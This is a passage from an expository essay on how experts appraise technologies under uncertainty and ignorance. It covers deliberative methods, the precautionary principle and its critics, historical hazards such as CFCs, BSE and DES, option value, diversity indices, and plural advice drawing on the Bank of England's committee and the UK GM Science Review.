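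### Q-method and deliberative groups

Q-method is useful when researchers want to know what views exist before they ask about options. Each participant arranges a few dozen statements about a topic on a grid, from those they disagree with most to those they agree with most. The grid has only a few places at each end, so participants have to decide which statements they feel most strongly about. If the topic were malaria, statistical analysis of the grids might reveal one group that trusts new technology and another that mainly distrusts the companies selling it.

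Q-method groups people statistically, so the grouping depends less on the researchers' impressions than in multi-criteria mapping, although they still choose the statements and decide how many groups to report. Q-method doesn't show which option each group would choose, or how that choice would change if things went badly. Coburn and colleagues suggest using it at the start of a project to help define the core options.

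Interviews also give people no chance to hear each other's arguments. *Deliberative mapping*, by Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, describes a method that combines scoring and weighting with group discussion. In a trial funded by the Wellcome Trust, four panels of citizens without specialist knowledge, from the London borough of Camden, worked through options for dealing with the shortage of kidneys for transplant over a few weeks, while experts carried out a parallel appraisal. According to the University of Sussex, some policies ranked clearly above others despite wide disagreement.

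Discussion lets people learn facts and correct misunderstandings. It also exposes them to group pressure, which is why organisers of expert elicitation collect answers in private. If a panel agrees at the end, its members may have convinced each other or just given in. Asking each member to score the options privately before and after the discussion would help show who changed their mind, and their notes might explain why.

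### Cost and the number of interviews

EJOLT's *Guide to MCE*, written for environmental justice groups, lists multi-criteria mapping as one of three methods that people can use with fairly limited means. This seems fair for a small study. Twelve interviews of two to three hours each take 24 to 36 hours, but 180 take 360 to 540. The team also has to telephone participants beforehand, transcribe the recordings and read the transcripts. Coburn and colleagues expect each transcript to contain ten to twenty-five passages worth marking, so 180 interviews would produce 1,800 to 4,500.

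The interviews are also tiring. Nine options and twelve criteria, both near the manual's limits, require 216 scores. Even if scoring takes the full ninety minutes, that leaves 25 seconds to give each score and explain it. Seven options and four criteria leave more than a minute and a half per score. An official who wants careful reasons should limit the number of options.

Few projects can run enough interviews for ordinary statistics, and the participants are not a random sample anyway. Coburn and colleagues aim to cover the full range of views, not to count how many people hold each one. If seven of twelve participants prefer nets, a minister can conclude that some informed people prefer them, and can read what they assumed, but can't conclude that most experts agree. This approach works only if the team has found all the important views. That is hard to prove, but it would be a useful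 sign if the last few interviews produced no new criteria or reasons.

### How much the researchers influence the result

The University of Sussex's page *Multi Criteria Mapping* presents the method as a way to limit the influence of researchers and their sponsors on an appraisal. Participants have more control than they would in an ordinary risk assessment, because they choose the criteria, scores and weights. But they have less control over the options than it seems. Suppose a ministry leaves bed nets off the core list and ten participants each add them. Each will define nets slightly differently, so the group charts will not show nets at all. The team could report the omission in words, but a minister may look only at the chart.

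Interviewers can affect the weights as well. Coburn and colleagues advise them to encourage people to split very broad criteria. If someone gives health a weight of 30 and cost 10, cost counts for a quarter of the total. If the interviewer then persuades them to split cost into buying, delivery and training, and they give each the minimum of 10, cost counts for half. A careful participant would raise the weight on health to 90 to compensate, but the interviewer may need to point this out.

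The manual recommends several checks on the researchers. More than one person should group the participants, and the team should record its choices and look for examples that contradict its findings. Each participant should see a draft in which only their own results are identified. The most useful check is to publish the scores, weights and notes, as far as confidentiality allows, so that critics can regroup the participants, correct the formulas and see whether the conclusions still hold.

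## Preparing for outcomes nobody has foreseen

Participants in multi-criteria mapping can score an option only on the harms they think of. In 1965 even the most varied panel would not have scored refrigerators lower for damaging the ozone layer. For such cases Stirling recommends monitoring, and choosing options that people can undo, change or survive. Ozone depletion and BSE are two of his standard examples of ignorance, but in both cases warnings came well before governments acted fully on them.

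### What people knew about CFCs and BSE

Before 1974, scientists thought CFCs were harmless and used them to trace how air moves between countries, according to The Conversation's *What are ozone depleting substances*. That year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases would end up. CFCs had been designed to be stable, which made them safe to use in a kitchen. Their stability also meant they would stay in the atmosphere for a hundred years or more, as a textbook from Macmillan explains, so they could reach the ozone layer in the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone.

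Some companies and governments acted quickly. Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s* shows that the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and that the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979. But governments did not agree on the Montreal Protocol, which cut production worldwide, until 1987, two years after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

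The ignorance therefore lasted from about 1930, when CFCs were new, until 1974. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* also dates the first clear signal for action to 1974, though it allows that people may have missed earlier clues. After that, ozone loss fell under strict uncertainty, but the ozone hole was a second surprise because scientists had expected a slow, slight loss around the world.

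BSE appeared in British cattle in 1986. Cattle caught it from feed made from the remains of other cattle. The infectious agent, which most scientists now believe is a misshapen protein, survived the processing. Cleeland (2018), in *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom*, counts 170,000 infected cattle, 4.4 million killed as a precaution, and 164 deaths in Britain from variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), the human form.

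Hardly anyone could have predicted BSE, the cattle disease, but an official committee did consider the danger to people in 1989. It judged harm to humans unlikely, and added that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. The government did not admit a possible link to human disease until March 1996, after doctors found ten unusual cases in patients under 42. The official inquiry, as quoted by EMFs.info, a website on electric and magnetic fields, found that most of those handling BSE believed it posed no risk to humans, but did not trust the public to stay equally calm. Many of the policy-makers later described their approach as ultra-precautionary. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone reject that description in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, arguing that the policies did not properly reflect the evidence available at the time.

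In his 2007 article, Stirling claims only that these problems began in ignorance. CFCs and the cattle disease did, but for most of the BSE crisis officials knew of the possible danger to people and treated its probability as negligible. This difference affects the remedy, because a minister in 1990 needed to take a warning seriously, but a refrigerator maker in 1965 had not received one.

### Monitoring, and when it comes too late

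British scientists in Antarctica had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs, so they knew what ozone levels were normal in spring. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites a Deloitte estimate that the Montreal Protocol would have come five to ten years later without their discovery of the hole. Nobody can check this estimate, but it gives some idea of how valuable a modest set of routine measurements can be. Australia, Britain and the United States set up stations after 1974 to measure CFCs, which was an easier job because scientists already knew which gas to look for.

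People notice some kinds of harm much sooner than others. According to the European Environment Agency, regulators acted promptly on three chemicals after only four to seven cases of harm. Two of them, the pregnancy drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) and vinyl chloride, used to make plastic, had caused very rare cancers. The third, a pesticide, had reduced workers' sperm counts. The first vCJD patients stood out because they were decades younger than most people with Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. A chemical that slightly raised the rate of a common cancer could harm far more people without any doctor noticing.

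Governments also spend little on looking for hazards. The agency reports that the European Union put €28.5 billion of public research money into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades, and that only about 3 per cent of it went to studying possible hazards.

Monitoring prevents a harm only if people can notice it, agree on the cause and act before the damage is done. DES caused cancer in the daughters of women who had taken the drug many years earlier. BSE also has a long incubation period, so when the first human cases appeared, the government could prevent further exposure but could not help those already infected. CFCs would have stayed in the air for decades even if production had stopped in 1974. A gene drive might spread through a whole mosquito population before a survey detected a problem. In cases like these, people need protection before release,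 through containment, smaller trials or a different technology.

### Decisions that are cheap to correct

David Collingridge, who described how technologies become harder to change as people learn what is wrong with them, concluded that decision-makers should expect to be mistaken. Under ignorance, they should choose options whose errors would be discovered quickly, do little harm in the meantime, and be quick and inexpensive to remedy, rather than the option with the best forecast.

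Suppose an electricity company expects demand to rise. It can order one large power station that takes ten years to build, or a series of small ones that take two years each. If demand stops rising in the third year, a company that chose the large station has to write off an unfinished building or pay for seven more years of work, while one that chose small stations can stop ordering them. In his later work, Collingridge listed four signs that a technology will be hard to correct: large units, high capital costs, long lead times and a need for special infrastructure.

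Stirling's entries under ignorance include reversibility, flexibility and resilience. A choice is reversible if people can get back to where they started, and flexible if they can switch to something else, as when a refrigerator factory can handle several gases. Resilience is the ability to keep working, or recover, after a shock. A hospital with a generator on the roof and a month's supply of medicines can cope with a flood, a strike or a power grid failure even if no one foresaw it.

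A reversible decision can still have irreversible effects. A company could stop selling CFC aerosols overnight, but it could not collect the gas it had already sold. Collingridge's test therefore has to cover the harm as well as the product.

Keeping things easy to change also has drawbacks. Investors will not pay for a railway that a government may close next year, and some of the most useful systems, such as sewers, are large, expensive and very hard to move. Collingridge's advice is most useful when two options offer similar benefits and one is much easier to abandon.

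### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Economists can quantify this in simple cases. Suppose a council is deciding whether to build houses on a riverside meadow that could never be restored afterwards. The town gains £6 million if the meadow plays no part in protecting it from floods, and loses £4 million if the meadow does. If both cases are equally likely, building now is worth £1 million on average. Never building is worth nothing, so the council would build.

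Now suppose a two-year study would settle the question, but the delay would cut the gain to £5.5 million. The council would build only if the study cleared the meadow, so waiting is worth half of £5.5 million, or £2.75 million. That is £1.75 million more than building now, because the council can use what it learns before doing something irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this reasoning in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Economists call the benefit of being able to learn first "option value" or, more strictly, "quasi-option value".

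The council should build now if waiting would cut the gain to less than £2 million. Waiting is also pointless if nobody will learn anything until the houses are built.

This calculation doesn't work under ignorance, but a rougher version needs less information. Suppose removable houses cost £1 million more than ordinary ones and would save £8 million if the council ever had to clear the site. They are worth the extra cost if there is more than a one in eight chance of having to clear it for any reason, whether flooding, poisoned soil or something nobody has thought of. People can still argue about whether the chance is that high, but they can at least look up how often councils have had to abandon similar sites.

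### Measuring diversity

Using several technologies at once means that a hidden fault in one does not disable everything. Stirling measures this with an index that adds up, over every pair of options, their two shares multiplied by the distance between them:

*D* = Σ *d*<sub>ij</sub>*p*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>j</sub> are the shares of options *i* and *j*, and *d*<sub>ij</sub> measures how different they are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Each pair counts once. Suppose one country gets half its electricity from wind and half from nuclear power, which an analyst places 0.9 apart. Another gets equal shares from three similar designs of gas-fired power station, each placed 0.1 from the others.

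- Wind and nuclear: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225
- Three gas designs: 3 × (1/3 × 1/3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.033

The country with fewer options scores almost seven times as high, because its options are less likely to share a fault. The score also depends on balance, and would fall to 0.081 if wind grew to 90 per cent and nuclear power shrank to 10.

Stirling's diversity index depends on the distances someone chooses between options. Coal and gas are close together for a person worried about carbon dioxide, but far apart for a person worried about a foreign government closing a pipeline. Under ignorance, nobody knows which differences will matter. Refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam looked like separate industries until 1974, when research linked the CFCs used in all of them to ozone loss. The index measures only the differences people already know about, so a high score offers less protection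 than it appears to.

Diversity also costs money. A country with five kinds of power station has to train five sets of engineers, misses some of the savings from building one design many times, and gets part of its electricity from sources that were not its first choice.

Diversity changes the pattern of losses but does not necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose every technology has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that forces people to stop using it, and that the faults are independent. A country that relies on one technology has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. A country that relies equally on two has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and an 18 per cent chance of losing half. The average loss is a tenth in both cases. Diversity is worth paying for if losing everything would be more than twice as bad as losing half, as it would be with electricity.

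The argument for diversifying across technologies is weaker when a technology harms other people instead of failing its users. If two technologies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault, the chance that at least one has a fault is 19 per cent. Splitting use between two chemicals halves the amount of each, but half the usual amount of a dangerous chemical may still do serious damage.

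### Precautionary appraisal

Stirling's 2016 paper lists 17 features of precautionary appraisal. The last covers reversibility, flexibility, diversity and resilience, while the other 16 concern how assessors look for problems. Most of the examples come from a history of hazards that Stirling helped edit for the European Environment Agency.

| What assessors should do | Case that illustrates it |
|---|---|
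| Search for blind spots and dissenting scientific views | Assumptions about how acid gases spread through the air |
| Look at proxies for harm, such as how long a substance lasts | MTBE, a fuel additive that seemed harmless |
| Follow a product through its whole life | PCBs, which escaped when people scrapped old electrical equipment |
| Allow for people breaking the rules | Large-scale misuse of antimicrobials in animal feed |
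| Examine the claimed benefits as well as the risks | DES, the pregnancy drug |
| Use knowledge from outside the specialist disciplines | What birdwatchers knew about fish stocks |
| Pay for research on unanswered questions | BSE, where such research was missing for long periods |

DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages, is a good example of how regulators can prevent harm without foreseeing it. A 1953 trial found that the drug did not prevent miscarriages, but American doctors went on prescribing it until 1971. A regulator who had asked whether it worked could have ended its use without knowing that it would cause cancer.

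Stirling and his colleagues chose these features after they knew how each case had ended. Finding the question that would have exposed a known disaster is easier than showing that an agency asking all 17 questions about every product would have found the disasters among the many harmless products that also raise doubts. The screening step is supposed to keep the agency's work manageable.

Stirling stresses that precautionary appraisal need not end in a ban. It may lead to a label, a licence, a stricter standard, a monitoring scheme or a rule about who pays for damage. He also argues that holding back one technology helps competing ones, so precaution steers innovation rather than stopping it. This argument is persuasive when good alternatives exist, as they did for CFC aerosols, but much less so when a disease has only one promising treatment.

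### Can precaution tell anyone what to do?

In 2007 the journal *EMBO Reports* published opposing articles on this question. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) begins with a 2006 drug trial in London in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill soon after receiving an antibody called TGN1412. Investigators blamed an unprecedented biological action of the drug, not an error by the companies. Peterson argues that requiring sufficient knowledge before proceeding would prohibit most clinical trials, which are the only way to learn whether drugs are safe.

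His general argument has two parts. Supporters of precaution rarely commit themselves to an exact rule, and without one the principle has no implications for what to do. If they do state a rule, he argues, it will conflict with basic principles of rational choice. He assumes that any version of precaution must include at least this condition: if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, people should prefer the other act. He then cites his own proof that this is inconsistent with three other conditions:

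- Dominance: an act that is never worse than another, and sometimes better, is preferable.
- Total order: people can rank any two acts, and their rankings are consistent.
- The Archimedean condition: if an act becomes worse because a milder outcome gives way to a nastier but non-fatal one, some reduction in the chance of death would exactly make up for it.

The precaution condition conflicts with the Archimedean condition. Suppose one drug gives most patients headaches and kills 20 in 100,000, while a second causes more fevers, fewer headaches and fewer deaths. The Archimedean condition implies that there is some lower number of deaths, say 15, at which the two drugs are exactly as good as each other. But the precaution condition implies that the second drug is better whenever it kills fewer people, so at 15 deaths it would have to be both better than the first drug and exactly as good.

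In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem disputes three of the proof's premises. One doubtful assumption is that every version of precaution includes Peterson's condition that the smallest difference in the chance of death outweighs everything else. The best-known version, Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A government can follow Principle 15 and still weigh deaths against fevers.

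Stirling replied in the same issue that precaution is a general principle, not a decision rule. Under this principle, regulators give health and the environment the benefit of the doubt and use a wider range of methods to find out what might go wrong. He added that risk assessment does not provide a valid decision rule under uncertainty, ambiguity or ignorance either.

The two are closer than this suggests. Peterson accepts precaution as a guide to belief: when assessing risks, it is worse to miss a real danger than to suspect a harmless product. He writes that people who had expected trouble in the drug trial would have treated the volunteers one at a time. That would also have satisfied Collingridge, since the first volunteer's reaction would have protected the other five. But two of the claims in Peterson's article are hard to reconcile. He says that people should presume a new substance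 dangerous until science shows it to be safe, but also that the burden of proof should not be reversed.

Stirling answers the criticism that precaution is inconsistent better than the criticism that it is empty. After a precautionary appraisal, the regulator knows more about the options but still has to choose one. Stirling compares precaution to legal principles such as proportionality, which also need detailed methods before anyone can apply them. The comparison is fair, but it means a minister cannot justify a particular ban just by citing the precautionary principle.

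### Risks on every side

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing principle*, arguing that every option carries risks. If people must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, they must also avoid regulating, because regulation can cause harm too. The principle then forbids every option, including doing nothing.

The preservation of meat with nitrites looks like a case of this kind. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did. In 1978 American regulators kept nitrites legal but lowered the permitted amount in bacon and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the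 start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals.

Stirling would reply to Sunstein that precaution applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, so the regulator has to compare them and may find a better one in the process. He would add that the Rio version applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, which excludes many of the risks Sunstein has in mind. This reply does not work when every option carries such a threat. A gene drive could do irreversible ecological damage, but without it many more people may die of malaria. Precaution gives a ministry reason to study both dangers thoroughly, but no way to decide which is worse.

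A related problem is knowing when to lift a precautionary restriction. Guiaşu and Tindale (2023), in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, complain that some biologists treat every introduced species as a potential threat because it might become harmful later, perhaps after centuries. No evidence could rule out that possibility, so a precautionary restriction needs a review date and a statement of what evidence would end it.

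### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics also say that precaution makes governments regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), collected 88 cases in which somebody had made this complaint. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist.

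Only four of the 88 cases that critics had called false alarms really were, all of them American. They were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, reluctance to approve food irradiation, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In the rest, governments had never regulated, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the dispute weighed one risk against another, as with nitrites.

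The flu case began when twelve soldiers at a New Jersey army base fell ill, one of whom died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials halted the programme because of reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths, and it was more common among vaccinated people. No flu epidemic followed. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have kept the choice open. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

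Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments missed. Their count is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, because most entries did not belong on them. But the four false alarms they found among 88 cases cannot show how often precaution goes wrong, because the cases came from complaints, many of them in the same few books, and not from a sample of precautionary regulations. The missed dangers in the European Environment Agency's histories were also a selection, so nobody can compare the two totals.

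The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low by excluding excessive rules against small but real risks, which are part of what critics object to. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, false alarms would make up more than a third of the list. Some cases may never be settled, because once a government bans a product, researchers have less reason to study it and no longer have users to observe. No one can identify the people harmed when a regulator wrongly keeps a useful drug off the market, whereas people harmed by a missed danger eventually become patients.

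## Turning several expert answers into one decision

A minister with a chart of conflicting rankings still has to choose. Stirling wants advisers to help by giving "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable answers and links each one to the assumptions, values and questions behind it. In *Looking to the Future of Food Governance* (2015), slides for the European Food Safety Authority, he summarises this as "if A, then x; if B, then y".

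### The same advice written two ways

Suppose nine advisers report on whether the health ministry should release its engineered mosquitoes now, release them in stages or hold them back. A consensus statement might read:

> The committee considers that a staged release offers the best balance of benefit and risk, subject to careful monitoring.

The same nine people could instead write:

> We agree on how many malaria cases each option would prevent or cause. We disagree about how likely the parasite is to adapt, and about whether any release is acceptable. The table assumes that the minister wants the fewest cases on average. A minister who most wants to avoid the worst result should hold back, whatever the chance that the parasite adapts.

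| If the minister accepts that | The answer is | Members and their reasons | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that the parasite adapts is below 1 in 3 | Release now | Three: it did not adapt in two years of laboratory tests | Signs of adaptation in any field trial |
| The chance is between 1 in 3 and 3 in 5 | Release in stages | Four: it has adapted to drugs, but mosquitoes work differently | Several seasons of field results, good or bad |
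| The chance is above 3 in 5 | Hold back | One: laboratory tests are too small to be reassuring | Several seasons without adaptation |
| Nobody should release an organism they cannot recall | Hold back | One, on principle | A mosquito that dies out unless people keep releasing it |

Either version could lead the minister to a staged release. But with only the consensus statement, the minister would not know that just four of the nine preferred that option, or when to reconsider the decision.

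Advisers who agree on all the facts can still give different answers if each has a different question in mind. Stirling points out that regulators may ask what is best, what is safest, what is tolerable, or whether something is worse than what people already have.

### Opening up and closing down

Stirling (2008), in *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"*, separates appraisal from commitment, such as spending money or passing a law. A government can therefore open up its appraisal to several answers and still commit to a single option.

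Involving the public does not guarantee opening up. Levidow (2022) studied exercises in which members of the public assessed farm biotechnology. The organisers drew boundaries between biotechnology and its alternatives, between science and policy, and between the roles of experts and lay people, and some participants challenged them. Levidow concludes that the exercises helped somewhat to hold governments to account for their safety criteria, but not for their choice of which innovations to pursue.

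Stirling explains the preference for single answers mainly by the need for justification. In its weak form, officials want to be able to defend whatever they decide, while in its strong form, somebody wants support for a decision they already favour. A single figure looks like something any competent person would have found, so officials hope it will win trust and acceptance. If the decision goes badly, they can blame the figure. The 2015 slides add legal liability, the limits of insurance and the narrow remits of agencies as further reasons. Stirling thinks interested parties also have a reason to press for single answers, because whoever gets their numbers accepted gets to define the "objective" view.

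The evidence for this explanation is mostly case studies and Stirling's own experience, including the civil servants who saw no use for his crop study. Levidow's findings fit it too, but they also fit more ordinary explanations. An official who has to print one safety limit on a label needs one number, and a busy official wants a short report. A better test of whether blame matters would be to compare agencies that often face lawsuits with similar agencies that rarely do.

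Blame can also push an institution to publish more disagreement. The Bank of England began to do so in 2025, after Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed its forecasting. In *Time to make doves cry*, Chadha welcomes this as part of the response to the failure to control inflation in 2021–23. Publishing several forecasts may itself protect the forecaster, since nobody can prove three scenarios wrong if the Bank calls none of them its best guess.

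### Nine votes on one interest rate

Stirling holds up the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee as a model for scientific advisers. Its nine members aim to keep inflation at 2 per cent by setting Bank Rate, which guides borrowing costs in Britain. The committee already published each member's vote when Stirling praised it in 2010. According to Reuters, the committee first set out individual members' views in November 2025.

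That month the committee voted 5–4 to keep the rate at 4 per cent. In the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), the governor, Andrew Bailey, explains that he found the case for lower inflation more convincing than the case for higher inflation, but wanted more than one month of good data before voting for a cut. Readers could see how fragile the majority was and what might end it before the committee cut the rate in December.

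By April 2026 a war in the Middle East had raised energy prices, and the Bank of England replaced its central forecast with three scenarios. In scenario A, energy prices follow market expectations, and firms and workers do not respond with further price and wage rises. In scenario B, energy prices are higher and there is some such response. In scenario C, energy prices are higher still and the response is stronger. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee voted 8–1 to hold the rate at 3.75 per cent. Four of the members' explanations in the Bank's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026) show how widely their views differed.

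| Member | View of the scenarios | Vote | What would change the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swati Dhingra | Not strongly attached to any | Hold | A swift end to the conflict and much cheaper energy would justify a cut |
| Dave Ramsden | Equal weight on A and B | Hold | Would consider a rise under B |
| Catherine Mann | Expects a stronger response from firms and workers than in the scenarios | Hold | Would expect to vote for a rise if inflation and expectations kept rising |
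| Huw Pill | Sees a risk of higher inflation in all three | Raise to 4% | None given |

Three people with quite different forecasts voted the same way, and each named a condition for changing course. In November 2026 the committee raised the rate to 4 per cent by another 8–1 vote. Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* that six members had opposed a rise at the previous vote. According to Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026), Mann dissented because she wanted a rise twice as large.

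Members' stated reasons appear to be connected to their votes. In *Narratives under the microscope*, Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov (2026) used large language models to extract members' views from transcripts of meetings in 2015–2017. Views on both inflation and growth predicted votes for higher rates, while only views on growth explained votes for cuts. The Bank releases transcripts years later, a delay that Warsh recommended in *Transparency and accountability at the BoE* to protect genuine deliberation. The study is therefore better evidence of what members tell each other than of how frank their published paragraphs are.

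Some insiders think the Bank has gone too far. In the Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026), Pill complains that scenarios encourage members to focus on their own views at the expense of the collective one. Central Banking's *BoE's MPC statements not sufficiently 'collective', says Bean* reports a similar complaint from Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor. Brown (2026), in *April 2026 BoE Review*, written for a broker, found the scenarios "too disparate to provide any signal at all". Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) reports that traders cut the probability of a June rise from 70 per cent to about 60 after the April announcement, though they were reacting to the vote and to warnings about growth as well as to the scenarios.

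Taylor (2026), another member of the committee, makes a more useful criticism in *Central reservations*. The three scenarios changed two assumptions at once, so readers could not tell which mattered. When he plotted all nine combinations, energy prices accounted for most of the differences in the first year, and the response of wages and prices mattered more in the second and third. He also notes that Bank staff put scenario C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile, so anyone who gave the three scenarios equal weight would have worried far too much about C. Advisers on mosquitoes or chemicals could avoid both problems by changing one assumption at a time and labelling extreme cases.

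The committee shows that people can publish their disagreements and still decide on time. It has several advantages that scientific advisers lack, though:

- It votes on one number, eight times a year, and can reverse itself. The rate went from 4 per cent to 3.75 and back again in about a year, but nobody could recall a gene drive.
- Inflation figures arrive every month. Even so, Taylor expects little evidence about the response of wages and prices within the first twelve months, and the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) notes that inflation has been above target for most of the last five years.
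- The target settles much of the argument about what counts as success. Members can still disagree about values, as Dhingra did when she wrote that there was a limit to the lost output people should accept.
- Its members are all specialists in economics and monetary policy, and they make the decision themselves. Most scientific committees have to hand theirs to a minister.

The committee is therefore good evidence for plural advice under strict uncertainty, and much weaker evidence for its use under ambiguity.

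### The GM Science Review

The UK's GM Science Review of 2003 also had to deal with ambiguity. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a panel whose members ranged from supporters to opponents of GM crops. According to slides by his colleague Dalton (2003), the panel's questions about each topic included what the range of views was, how good the evidence was, whether scientists generally agreed, and whether the issue was unique to GM.

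The first report of the GM Science Review Panel (2003), published in July, found no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops but did not give them blanket approval, according to Times Higher Education's *Science review uncovers GM angst* (2003). GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM, copied press reports in *More on science review* that describe a "very low" risk to human health and doubts about the effects on wildlife.

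Stirling, who sat on the panel, recalls that reporting different views helped supporters and critics to work together, because neither side had to defeat the other. He was partly judging his own work, since GMWatch's *Deplorable attack on GM critic* credits him with an important role in developing how the panel reported uncertainties and gaps. Other accounts are mixed. Simon Bright, a panel member who had worked for the biotechnology company Syngenta, told the Open University that when people expressed opposite views, King would detect "areas of convergence". That sounds more like a skilled search for consensus than preserving disagreement. Ten days before publication, the Independent reported that the panel was struggling to agree and that the headline message was at stake.

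One member, Carlo Leifert, resigned because he thought the review was heading towards a message that there was nothing to worry about. But Pete Riley, who led Friends of the Earth's campaign against GM, says in Times Higher Education's *Leifert walkout is 'premature'* that King handled the gaps and divergent views "reasonably well". Because Riley opposed GM, his praise supports Stirling's account better than Stirling's own memory does.

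Dissent also carried personal risk. The Independent's *The GM plot* reported that a scientist had tried and failed to undermine Stirling's position. The panel's draft minutes, reproduced in GMWatch's *Another science review panelist complains of pressure and intimidation*, record the concern that members should be able to contribute without fear of "clandestine attempts" to damage their research, standing or funding. The scientist was not on the panel, and King deplored the attempt, so it is weak evidence of what the government wanted. But it suggests that advisers who put their names to minority views need protection.

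The decision belonged to ministers, who were also waiting for work on public opinion and costs. In March 2004 they backed one GM maize with conditions and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, relying mainly on results from farm trials that came out after the panel's first report. Published disagreement had not prevented a decision, but little of that decision can be credited to the review. Stirling wrote in 2010 that nobody had repeated the review's experiment.

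### Can people misuse stated disagreement?

When experts give several answers, readers can pick the one they like. On the day the GM review came out, Greenpeace's *"Independent" review of GM science released* (2003) reported the review's finding of low health risks, then added Greenpeace's own view that it was too soon to tell. FAO, the United Nations food agency, drew on the same review when it wrote that scientists had judged the available GM foods safe to eat, though it acknowledged that gaps remained. But readers can be selective with single figures too, as the 63 energy studies showed. Under conditional advice, a minister who wants to release the mosquitoes has to accept publicly that the parasite probably won't adapt. The minister can still choose the convenient answer, but critics can see which assumption to challenge.

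Listing several answers may also make a fringe view look as respectable as a common one. Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, recommend stating how common each interpretation is among scientists. This helps, but popularity is a poor measure of quality. Henry (2010), in *Scientific Uncertainty and Fabricated Uncertainty*, proposes asking whether a view has a coherent theory (even if incomplete), a broad body of evidence that fits it, and scrutiny from specialists.

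Henry's example is BSE. The British government argued that beef was safe because of a "barrier between species", although nobody had tested the idea for this disease, and a cat then caught it. Stanley Prusiner's theory that proteins could be infectious was unfinished, but he had solid results from mice. By Henry's standard, advisers should have taken Prusiner's view seriously and been much more doubtful about the official one. But Henry was writing after Prusiner had won a Nobel Prize, and the comparison would have been harder to make at the time.

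Some people create doubt on purpose. Henry quotes a memo in which the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republican candidates to keep "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" in the debate about global warming. Tobacco companies had used the same strategy, which works only if people accept that governments must wait for certainty. Advisers who give conditional advice say which action follows from each view and ask doubters what evidence would change their minds, which makes pure delay harder to defend. Someone who wants delay could still ask for evidence that takes ten years to collect, so advisers also need a fixed date for the decision. Many scientific committees, unlike the Monetary Policy Committee, don't have one.

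Disclosing interests is another partial remedy. Elliott and Resnik describe a 2013 dispute over hormone-disrupting chemicals, in which 18 journal editors attacked a draft European policy as scientifically unfounded. An investigation found that 17 of them had ties to regulated industries. These ties do not prove the editors wrong. More importantly, Elliott and Resnik argue that both sides were making a value judgement about how much evidence to demand before regulating, while presenting it as a matter of science.

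The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because a minister reading the mosquito table has to judge how likely the parasite is to adapt, which any of the nine advisers could judge better. The advisers could do more of this work without hiding their differences. In this case, eight of the nine would rank a staged release first or second, and it would beat either alternative in a vote. Stating this alongside the table would give the minister a default choice, and the table would show when to depart from it. Advisers should also try to settle factual disputes among themselves first, so that the minister mostly has to choose between values.

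There is little evidence on how people respond to advice like this. Elliott and Resnik argue that hiding values may damage public trust, but they did not test this. The experiments on conflict aversion suggest a drawback, because people dislike disagreement between experts. Users of the American reports on drug prices, by contrast, wanted less emphasis on single estimates, but they were already familiar with such reports. A ministry could run its own test by giving half its officials the consensus statement and the other half the table. It could then tell both groups that the parasite had begun to adapt in a neighbouring country and see which group reconsidered.

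## AI hazards with known outcomes, from counted accidents to disputed forecasts

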